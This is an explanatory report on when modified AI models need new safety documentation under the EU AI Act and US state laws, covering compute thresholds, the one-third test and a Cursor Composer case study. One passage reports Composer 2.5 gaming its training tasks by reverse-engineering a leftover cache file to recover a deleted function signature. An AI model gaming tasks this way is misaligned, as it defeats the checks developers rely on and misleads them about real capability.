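# When an Updated AI Model Needs New Safety Documentation: Modification Thresholds in EU and US State Law

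## Why does it matter whether an updated model counts as new?

Companies that develop large AI models keep changing them after release. They train them further, fix faults, connect them to other software and often let outside companies adapt them. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the more capable models to publish or keep documents about them, covering matters such as how the developer trained the model, what it is for and, for the most powerful models, which serious risks the developer assessed. Each document describes the model as it was on a particular day. Modification thresholds are the legal tests for how much a model has to change before someone must revise the document or write a new one.

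Suppose a developer releases a model in March with a safety document, which reports that the model refused 97% of test requests for help with dangerous chemistry and failed every long hacking exercise. The document accurately describes the released model because the developer tested that version.

In June the developer trains the model a little more, on about twenty thousand example conversations, because users complained that it refused harmless questions. The model has the same chemistry knowledge as before, but it may refuse fewer requests for it. The 97% figure came from the earlier version, which nobody uses any more. It might still be right for the new version, but someone has to repeat the test to find out.

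In September the developer gives the model two tools, a web browser and a terminal for running programs. This involves no training, so the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are the same as in June. But the hacking exercises tested a model that could only write text. A model that can run its own code, read the error message and try again may well get further.

In December another company, which got the weights from the developer, trains the model on its own data and sells the result under its own name. The March document describes an earlier version of the product. The original developer may not know what the other company did, and the other company never ran the original tests.

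This story raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse. One is who must document a changed model, and the other is when a company must redo documentation that already exists. In June and September there is only one company, so the only question is whether it must redo its documentation. In December, it becomes unclear who must document the model.

### How a model changes, and how the law measures the change

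A developer builds a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each next one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to improve its predictions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main EU text on when changing a model creates new duties, describe this large training run as the one that builds a model's general capabilities.

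All training after that is post-training. Fine-tuning, which the developer did in June, continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without needing example answers, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes behaviour that earned high grades more likely.

To compare models, the three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission likes the measure because it folds the size of the model and the amount of data into one number that a company can estimate fairly easily. It also concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For many language models a short formula gives the estimate:

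C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from adding up the work per parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

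6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a small model by current standards, but it already exceeds the lowest relevant threshold. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, or images or video from text, is probably a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model, meaning its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California and New York set their threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations.

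Suppose the imaginary model has a trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. That took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so all three laws cover it. If June's conversations contained 50 million tokens, the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/400,000 of the original compute. This is also the ratio of tokens, because the parameter count is the same in both calculations. If the other company used 10 billion tokens in December, it used 1/2,000 of the original compute, while the Commission's indicative threshold for companies in that position is one third. September's tools used no training compute.

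The formula has limits. It suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. It can also undercount compute, because a developer may have its model generate far more training material than it ends up using. For a systemic-risk model, the European Commission wants developers to count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used for safety evaluations. A developer can instead estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30% for either method.

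A more basic problem is that compute measures the amount of training, not what the model learned from it. Training on fifty million tokens of French poetry can take the same amount of compute as training on fifty million tokens of compliance with dangerous requests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) mentions institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them with modest data and far less than a third of the original model's training compute. It gives no measurements, so this evidence is plausible but anecdotal. The Commission's own guidelines also treat tools as relevant to capabilities, advising providers who want to argue that their model lacks top-level capabilities to describe the tools they expect it to use.

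### What the documents contain

Under the AI Act, the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, defines a provider roughly as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the two main files that the provider of a general-purpose model keeps.

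The Act requires providers to keep two sets of documents up to date. The first is technical documentation for the authorities, which the provider must give to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, on request. It covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources, energy use and evaluation results. The second set is for companies that build products on the model, and the provider must supply it without being asked. It sets out the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its input and output formats, what a company needs to integrate it, and where the training data came from. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from both sets, unless it is a systemic-risk model. Every provider, open-source or not, also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

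Providers of systemic-risk models must also test their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories submit a Model Report to the AI Office for each systemic-risk model. This report is the nearest EU counterpart to the imaginary developer's March document.

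The American state laws rely more on publication. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic report gives only the developer's website and contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to meet their frontier AI framework. That framework is a separate public document about how the company handles catastrophic risk across its models. A developer can instead include the report's information in a system card or model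 card, the long technical description that many developers already publish with a model. New York borrowed California's language for its own transparency report, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An update therefore makes some documents more outdated than others. After June's fine-tuning, everything in California's basic report except the release date could still be true. A large developer's risk summaries might be wrong. The EU technical documentation is certainly incomplete, because it doesn't cover the new training stage or the new source of training data, and its evaluation results may also be out of date. September's tools don't affect the description of training, which is still accurate, but the evaluation results may no longer hold.

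### Three legal situations

The law treats a changed model differently depending on how the change came about, and there are three cases to keep apart.

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. A provider that carries out a new run and markets the result therefore has a new model and needs new documentation for it. Version numbers don't determine whether a model is new, so a company could sell several differently numbered products that all come from one pre-training run and, on the Commission's reading, have a single model. The state laws also require a transparency report for each new frontier model.

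In the June and September cases, the developer changed its own model. The Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its provider does to it after pre-training, before or after release. Under this lifecycle rule, the provider must keep the documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, assess and mitigate risks continuously, but it doesn't have to start the process over after an update. California and New York, by contrast, require a report for an existing frontier model if the developer has "substantially modified" it.

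Another company, known as a downstream modifier, makes the December change. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act sets no conditions for when the company doing it becomes the provider. The Act's definition of "substantial modification", as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, applies to AI systems, the finished products around a model. It also depends on a conformity assessment that the Act requires for high-risk systems but not for models. The Commission's guidelines fill this gap. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

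Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Retraining a model's weights goes further than any of these activities.

### Which rules already apply

| Law | Duties apply from | Penalties |
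|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market before then, 2 August 2027 | Fines since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Civil penalties, which the state's Attorney General enforces |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

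California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The state has since opened registration for large frontier developers, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

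The EU dates above still hold after the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it rewrote one paragraph, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give such a code general validity across the EU through a formal implementing act, although its 2025 guidelines still suggest it can. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. The regulation did not change the articles on documentation, systemic risk or fines for model providers. Outside that chapter, it extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model to include systems from other firms in the same corporate group.

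The amendment also left unchanged the transitional rule for older models, under which the compliance deadline can depend on whether an update counts as a new model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that grace period to such a model throughout its lifecycle. A company that released a model in June 2025 and fine-tunes it in December 2026 therefore still has eight months to bring its documentation into compliance. If it instead released a newly pre-trained model that December, the duties would apply immediately, and the company could be fined for breaching them.

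## When does modifying another company's model create new duties in the EU?

The company in the December example trained another developer's model on 10 billion tokens of its own data and sold the result under its own name. EU law requires it to provide documentation about the model only if it has become a provider, and the AI Act doesn't say when a company that modifies a model becomes one.

To fill the gap, the European Commission drew on ordinary product law. Its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, says a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. Turning a forklift into a crane would probably meet that test, but repainting it wouldn't. The Commission applies similar reasoning to AI models. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification brings about a "significant change"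 in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### The one-third test

That standard concerns what the modification did to the model. A significant change in any one of the three properties is enough, so a company that removed a model's refusals without teaching it anything new could in principle become a provider through systemic risk alone. To apply the standard directly, though, a company would have to test the model before and after, then decide whether the difference was significant, and the Commission gives no scale for that. It offers an indicative criterion instead, the one-third test:

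M > O / 3

M is the training compute used for the modification, and O is the training compute used for the original model. The hypothetical original model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. December's training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/670 of that. To reach the threshold, the company would have had to train the model on 6.7 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

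"Indicative" means that passing the threshold is evidence of a significant change, but the test is still whether the change is significant. A modification below the one-third threshold could therefore make a company a provider if it changed the model enough, and one above it might not if it changed the model very little. The Commission spells out such exceptions for its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models but not for modifications. However, it calls both thresholds indicative and says that every case needs its own assessment.

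The European Commission's General FAQ states the rule more absolutely than the guidelines do. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only this FAQ would conclude that a modification below that threshold could never make it a provider, however much the modification changed the model. A second FAQ, which the Commission publishes through its AI Act Service Desk, follows the guidelines: the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The guidelines deserve more weight than the General FAQ because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

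The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November without changing the test. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), last updated in May 2026, gives the same standard and one-third criterion. In it, Marta Fasan of the University of Trento summarizes the adopted version.

### Why the threshold is a share of the original

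An earlier draft seems to have used a fixed threshold. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes it as roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the compute at which a model would then have counted as general-purpose. December's company would have been at about eighteen times that threshold, but it falls far below the final one.

The European Commission defends the relative threshold with an argument about model size. Modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and the same data takes more compute on a larger model. With the usual formula of 6 × parameters (P) × tokens (D), the ratio of the modification to the original is:

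(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The parameter counts cancel, so for a simple fine-tune the one-third test compares the amount of fine-tuning data with the amount of original training data. Under a fixed threshold, the result would depend heavily on model size. Training on ten billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a trillion-parameter model but only about 9 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 1.54 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, only the company modifying the larger model would exceed it, even if both companies used the same dataset. The Commission wants to treat models the same way regardless of size. It also argues that the relative threshold doesn't discourage work on small models because, although their thresholds are lower, modifying them also takes less compute.

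The test also treats models differently depending on how long the original developer trained them. The longer the training, the more other companies can modify a model before they become providers. Two small models in the Commission's annex show this. One has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need 6 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. The other is larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need just 1.1 trillion.

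The Commission gives reasons for each duty that a modifier takes on at this threshold. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about such a large change, which justifies the technical documentation. A modification of that size has probably used a lot of data, which justifies the copyright policy and the training summary. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't explain why it should be a third instead of a tenth or a half.

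The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that "currently few modifications may meet the criterion". It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

### What goes into the count

"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a systemic-risk model, or when determining whether a model is one, it covers cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

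The difference can be large in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a company generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, the narrow count is about 6 operations per parameter for each token trained on. The cumulative count is about 26, because it adds 20 for generation. The Commission's rule that discarded samples count concerns unpublished synthetic data and doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the model's own attempts seem to qualify as such data.

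If a developer merges two existing models, or starts training from another model's weights, the cumulative compute of the result includes the compute that went into those weights. The Commission states this rule for a model's cumulative total and doesn't say whether it also applies to a modification under the one-third test. For example, averaging the weights of two similar models takes almost no new compute, so the modification might count for close to zero. But if the second model's past training counts as part of the modification, the modification's compute is about 100% of the original model's.

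Several kinds of compute stay out of the cumulative count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), which only diagnose the model
- research that helps only because people learn from it, including failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output
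- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

The exclusion for distillation is the most generous. A modifier can give its model some of a much stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's answers. The modifier must count the compute used for that training and, if the answers are unpublished, the compute used to generate them, but not the compute used to build the stronger model. Low-precision arithmetic costs the developer less but does not lower the count, because each operation counts the same.

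The Commission's 30% error margin matters more for a ratio than for a single total, because a ratio combines two estimates. If a developer estimates the original model's compute at 10^26 FLOP and the modifier estimates the modification's at 3 × 10^25, the estimated share is 30%, just under the threshold. If the modification actually used 30% less compute than estimated and the original used 30% more, the true share is about 16%. With the errors reversed, it is about 56%. The guidelines don't explain how to treat a result whose error margin crosses the threshold, so a careful company would keep its estimate well below it.

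### When nobody will say how much compute the original took

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission replaces the original model's compute with the threshold for its category, which is 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The modifier then takes a third of that threshold.

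| Original model | Threshold if the compute is known | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Other general-purpose model, 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The threshold falls to a tenth for the largest model in the table and to a thirtieth for the middle one. For a model just below 10^25 FLOP, it would fall to almost a hundredth. December's company would also stay below the fallback threshold, because it used 6 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model, far less than the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP allowed. If it had used the same compute to modify an ordinary general-purpose model whose training compute was secret, it would have become a provider.

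Not knowing the original model's compute therefore almost always puts the modifier in a worse position, which gives it a reason to ask the original developer for the figure or to calculate it. The modifier can often calculate it with a one-line formula if the parameter count and token count are published. The original developer decides whether to disclose the figure, even though the modifier bears the consequences.

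### What the new provider must document

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it can limit both sets of technical documents to the modification, including any new sources of training data. Its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If the company is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

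According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), the new material is meant to complement existing documentation. That documentation may not exist for free and open-source models, because their providers can be exempt from producing both sets of documentation. Open models are also the easiest for outsiders to modify, so a company that substantially retrains one might write a supplement to a document that nobody was required to produce.

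If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has top-level capabilities, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, from testing the model to reporting serious incidents. Only the ordinary documents are limited to the modification. The General FAQ omits the systemic-risk duties when it describes the duties after a significant modification as documenting the modification itself.

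The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans its compute in advance may therefore have to notify before training ends. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it. The company can argue at the same time that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

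In the December example, a company that actually trained on 7 trillion tokens would need to repeat the chemistry and hacking tests, or run better ones, on its own version. It couldn't rely on the results in the March document.

A company may also become a provider by marketing a modified model under its own name or trademark, even if the modification falls below the compute threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads the Blue Guide as suggesting this. The guidelines don't adopt it as a rule, and they say a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, which counts against Orrick's reading. But December's company did sell the model under its own name, so ignoring the argument would be unwise.

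### Fine-tuning through an API

The modifiers discussed so far have a copy of the weights, but many companies instead fine-tune through an application programming interface (API). The customer uploads example conversations, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the adapted version over the internet without receiving the weights.

The European Commission says in a footnote to its guidelines that it will decide case by case who modified such a model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. In the usual API arrangement, the original developer controls the weights, which suggests that it is the modifier. If so, the one-third test doesn't apply. Under the lifecycle rule, the adapted version is still the developer's own model, and the developer has to keep the model's documentation current.

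The customer also shapes the modification, since it chose the examples and decided what the adapted model was for. The Act's definition of a provider includes someone who has a model developed. In an example from the guidelines, one company builds a model on another's behalf, and the company that places it on the market is the provider. The European Commission's Service Desk FAQ adds that the company doing the training may not be the one in charge contractually, economically or technically. Who acted under whose authority depends partly on the contract.

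Most customers won't take on new duties even if they count as the modifier, because training on an uploaded dataset is tiny compared with the original training. The question matters more to the developer. If it counts as the modifier of every version it hosts, its documentation may have to account for thousands of adaptations that it ran but didn't design.

### Which model is the original?

The one-third test is designed for one original model and one modification. But companies modify models that others have already modified, and the same company may retrain a model every few months.

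Suppose company A trains a model, B modifies it using 30% of A's training compute, and C modifies B's version using 40% of A's training compute. If A's model counts as the original, C exceeds the one-third threshold. If B's version counts as the original, C falls below the threshold, because that version took 130% of A's compute and C's share of that is 31%. The guidelines don't settle which model counts as the original. The better reading is probably that A's does, since B stayed below a third and so, on the Commission's indication, didn't create a new model. If B had passed the threshold, it would have become a provider in its own right, and C would have had to measure its compute against that of B's model.

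Changes can still build up under that reading. If B and C each use 30% of A's training compute, neither is likely to become a provider, even though the final model has had 60% more training than the one A documented.

The same question arises when a single company modifies a model repeatedly. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. Four rounds of 10% each would total 40%, which is over the threshold, though no single round would come near it. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total because the Act and the guidelines emphasize a model's whole lifecycle and cumulative compute. This advice is sensible because, if rounds didn't add up, a company could avoid the duties by splitting one long training run into four short ones.

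### A real case: Cursor's Composer models

The Commission wrote that few modifications met the test, but it gave no examples. A good candidate now is Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all of the model's parameters.

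Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the base model and the rest was its own. The modification therefore took about three times the compute of the original model, which is nine times the one-third threshold. More generally, if the base model accounts for a share s of the total, the ratio of modification to original compute is (1 − s) / s, which exceeds one third whenever s is below three quarters.

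Cursor may define total compute differently from the Commission. Cursor's total could, for example, include the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which the narrow definition leaves out. But Composer 2 would drop below the threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's own compute counted.

The legal standard still requires a significant change, and the evidence for one here depends on the benchmark. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software engineering, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's test setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's own figures. The comparison with Moonshot's figure alone would suggest that very little had changed. The gain on CursorBench is still hard to dismiss, even though Cursor designed the benchmark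 and trained for that kind of work.

Three companies had some part in the training, but Cursor looks like the modifier on the Commission's criteria because it chose the data, ran the training and sells the product. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Fireworks ran the model while it generated attempts, and Cursor's own training system computed the updates and sent out the new weights.

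Composer 2 seems to count as a general-purpose model even though it specialises in coding. The Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as speech transcription, chess or weather modelling. But it counts code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Cursor might still argue that the model is too specialised to qualify, and no authority has ruled on the question.

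Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that it uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2 and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Reports put Cursor's share of the total compute at about 85%. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, attributes this figure to a graphic that Cursor published at the launch, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives the same figure. The text of Cursor's announcement doesn't include it, so the figure is second-hand. If it is right, the modification took about 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the threshold.

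Cursor's announcement also gives some support to the Commission's claim that an original provider can't foresee what a large modification will do. During training, Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated ways around its tasks. In one case it reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover a function signature that Cursor had deleted for the exercise. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the training, which Moonshot could not do.

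If Cursor is a provider, what it must document depends on whether Composer is a systemic-risk model, and for that the cumulative compute has to be estimated from incomplete figures. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token: 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's guide to the model, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters in the usual formula, the base model took roughly:

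6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below 10^25, so on this estimate the Act wouldn't presume that Kimi K2.5 is a systemic-risk model, and Composer wouldn't automatically inherit that status. But Composer's cumulative count includes the compute used to produce the weights Cursor started from. The last row below is the base figure divided by its share of the total.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
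|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of total compute | about 25% | about 15% |
| Modification compared with base | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| Modification compared with one-third threshold | 9 times | 17 times |
| Cumulative compute (estimate) | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The estimate for Composer 2 is too close to 10^25 to tell whether the model exceeded it. If the base model accounted for 30% of the total instead of 25%, the total would be just under 10^25. The estimate for Composer 2.5 is further above 10^25, and the true total would still exceed it even if it were 30% lower than estimated. Any training that Moonshot did beyond the 15.5 trillion tokens would raise both estimates. Cursor's own token counts would help, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

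None of this shows that Cursor has missed a duty. The estimate relies on a second-hand token count and rounded shares, and a provider above 10^25 FLOP can still argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. A notification also might not be visible from outside, because the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page on how to comply, directs companies to submit notifications through a confidential platform.

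Cursor's next model should be simpler to classify. The company says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Because that model has no outside base model, the one-third compute threshold won't apply, and whoever places it on the EU market under its own name will be its provider from the start.

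## When must a developer revise its EU documentation for its own model?

Cursor probably became a provider by retraining Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had done the same training itself, the Commission would have treated the result as the same model, and Moonshot would only have had to update its existing documentation.

### The lifecycle rule

Under the lifecycle rule in the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pre-training run, and however much compute that takes. This includes work a contractor does on the provider's behalf.

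The provider must therefore keep the technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle. Its copyright policy applies for the same period, and one policy can cover all its models. The guidelines refer to a separate template for the public summary of training content. The continuous risk assessment for a systemic-risk model can include more thorough measures "at regular intervals and before key decisions".

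Later training still adds to the model's cumulative compute. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model is a systemic-risk model. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, the same deadline that applies to modifiers. The Commission therefore expects providers that start below 10^25 FLOP to track their compute for the model's whole lifecycle. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

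### What the April 2025 draft would have required

The Commission first considered a stricter rule. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, separated "distinct models" from "model versions" and applied a one-third test to the original developer as well. It measured the developer's later training against a third of the classification thresholds, which gave two fixed limits:

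- Above roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the modified model would have been a distinct model for the duties that all providers have.
- Above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk, which would have made it a distinct model for the systemic-risk duties too.

For the imaginary trillion-parameter model, those limits are about 500 million and 500 billion tokens of further training. June's fine-tuning on 50 million tokens would have produced only a new version. Training on 5 billion tokens would have produced what counts as a distinct model for the purposes of technical documentation and the training summary, but only a new version for the purposes of systemic risk.

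Under the draft, a distinct model would have needed its own technical documentation, training summary and risk assessment. For a new version, the developer would have updated the existing documentation at release, and the draft left open whether the version also needed a new risk assessment. The AI Office warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change, and the final guidelines changed it so that the compute threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of the two texts, confirms this change.

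The European Commission says it chose a broad meaning of "model" for the final rule because it is difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Developers distil models into smaller ones, merge their weights or quantise them (store the weights at lower precision), and often do several of these in turn. Any boundary would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, but the Commission accepted an arbitrary boundary for downstream modifiers. There is probably a better reason for treating original developers differently. They already have duties, so the rule only needs to settle how they carry them out, while the threshold for downstream modifiers helps determine whether they have any duties at all.

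The final rule also avoids a problem the draft would have had with very large models. A third of 10^25 FLOP is less than 3% of the imaginary model's original compute, so a single substantial round of reinforcement learning could have required a complete new set of documents. But the final rule relies more on the developer's judgement, because the developer has to decide whether its earlier documentation is still accurate. Under the draft, anyone who knew how much compute an update used could have worked out whether it needed separate documentation.

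### What makes a Model Report out of date

For systemic-risk models, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the most detailed rules for that decision. Each Model Report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

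- One of the conditions has occurred under which, according to the report itself, the justification would no longer hold.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", for example.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
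- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because much better testing methods have appeared.

Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, such as use certain tools or access certain computer systems. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while running, and more of it can let a model reason for longer before answering.

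None of these grounds depends on how much training compute an update used. If June's fine-tuning made the model much more willing to help with dangerous chemistry, it materially changed the model's propensities. Adding a browser and terminal in September changed the model's affordances without any training. The developer might have to update its Model Report in both months.

"Materially" is hard to interpret because the Code's glossary doesn't define it. In practice, whether a developer must update its report depends a lot on the safety margin in the original. Signatories must leave this margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable, and it has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. A developer that released a model just below its own limit may have to update the report after the next round of training, whereas a wide margin leaves room for several small improvements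 before the justification fails. The report must also describe how the developer plans to develop the model over the following six months, so the AI Office should have some warning of larger changes.

A developer also needs a way to notice changes. Signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in their Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how they manage systemic risk. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new tool. After release, they must monitor the model, for example through user feedback and bug bounties. They must also generally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards. If the lighter tests are weak, a developer can miss a material change and have no reasonable grounds to update its documentation.

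### Deadlines for the update

A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The assessment involves identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

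The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that makes a material change every two weeks would have to run assessments in parallel or bundle its changes. When the grounds for an update are external, such as an incident, the developer only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them.

The updated report includes a changelog with a version number, a date, and a description of what changed and why. The signatory must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update internally. The signatory can delay this by up to 15 business days if it immediately provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training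 technique.

The AI Office might therefore receive the report after customers have started using the new version. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve an update before release.

### The six-monthly update

The Code also sets a fixed interval. If a model is among a signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It can skip this update in three situations:

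- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
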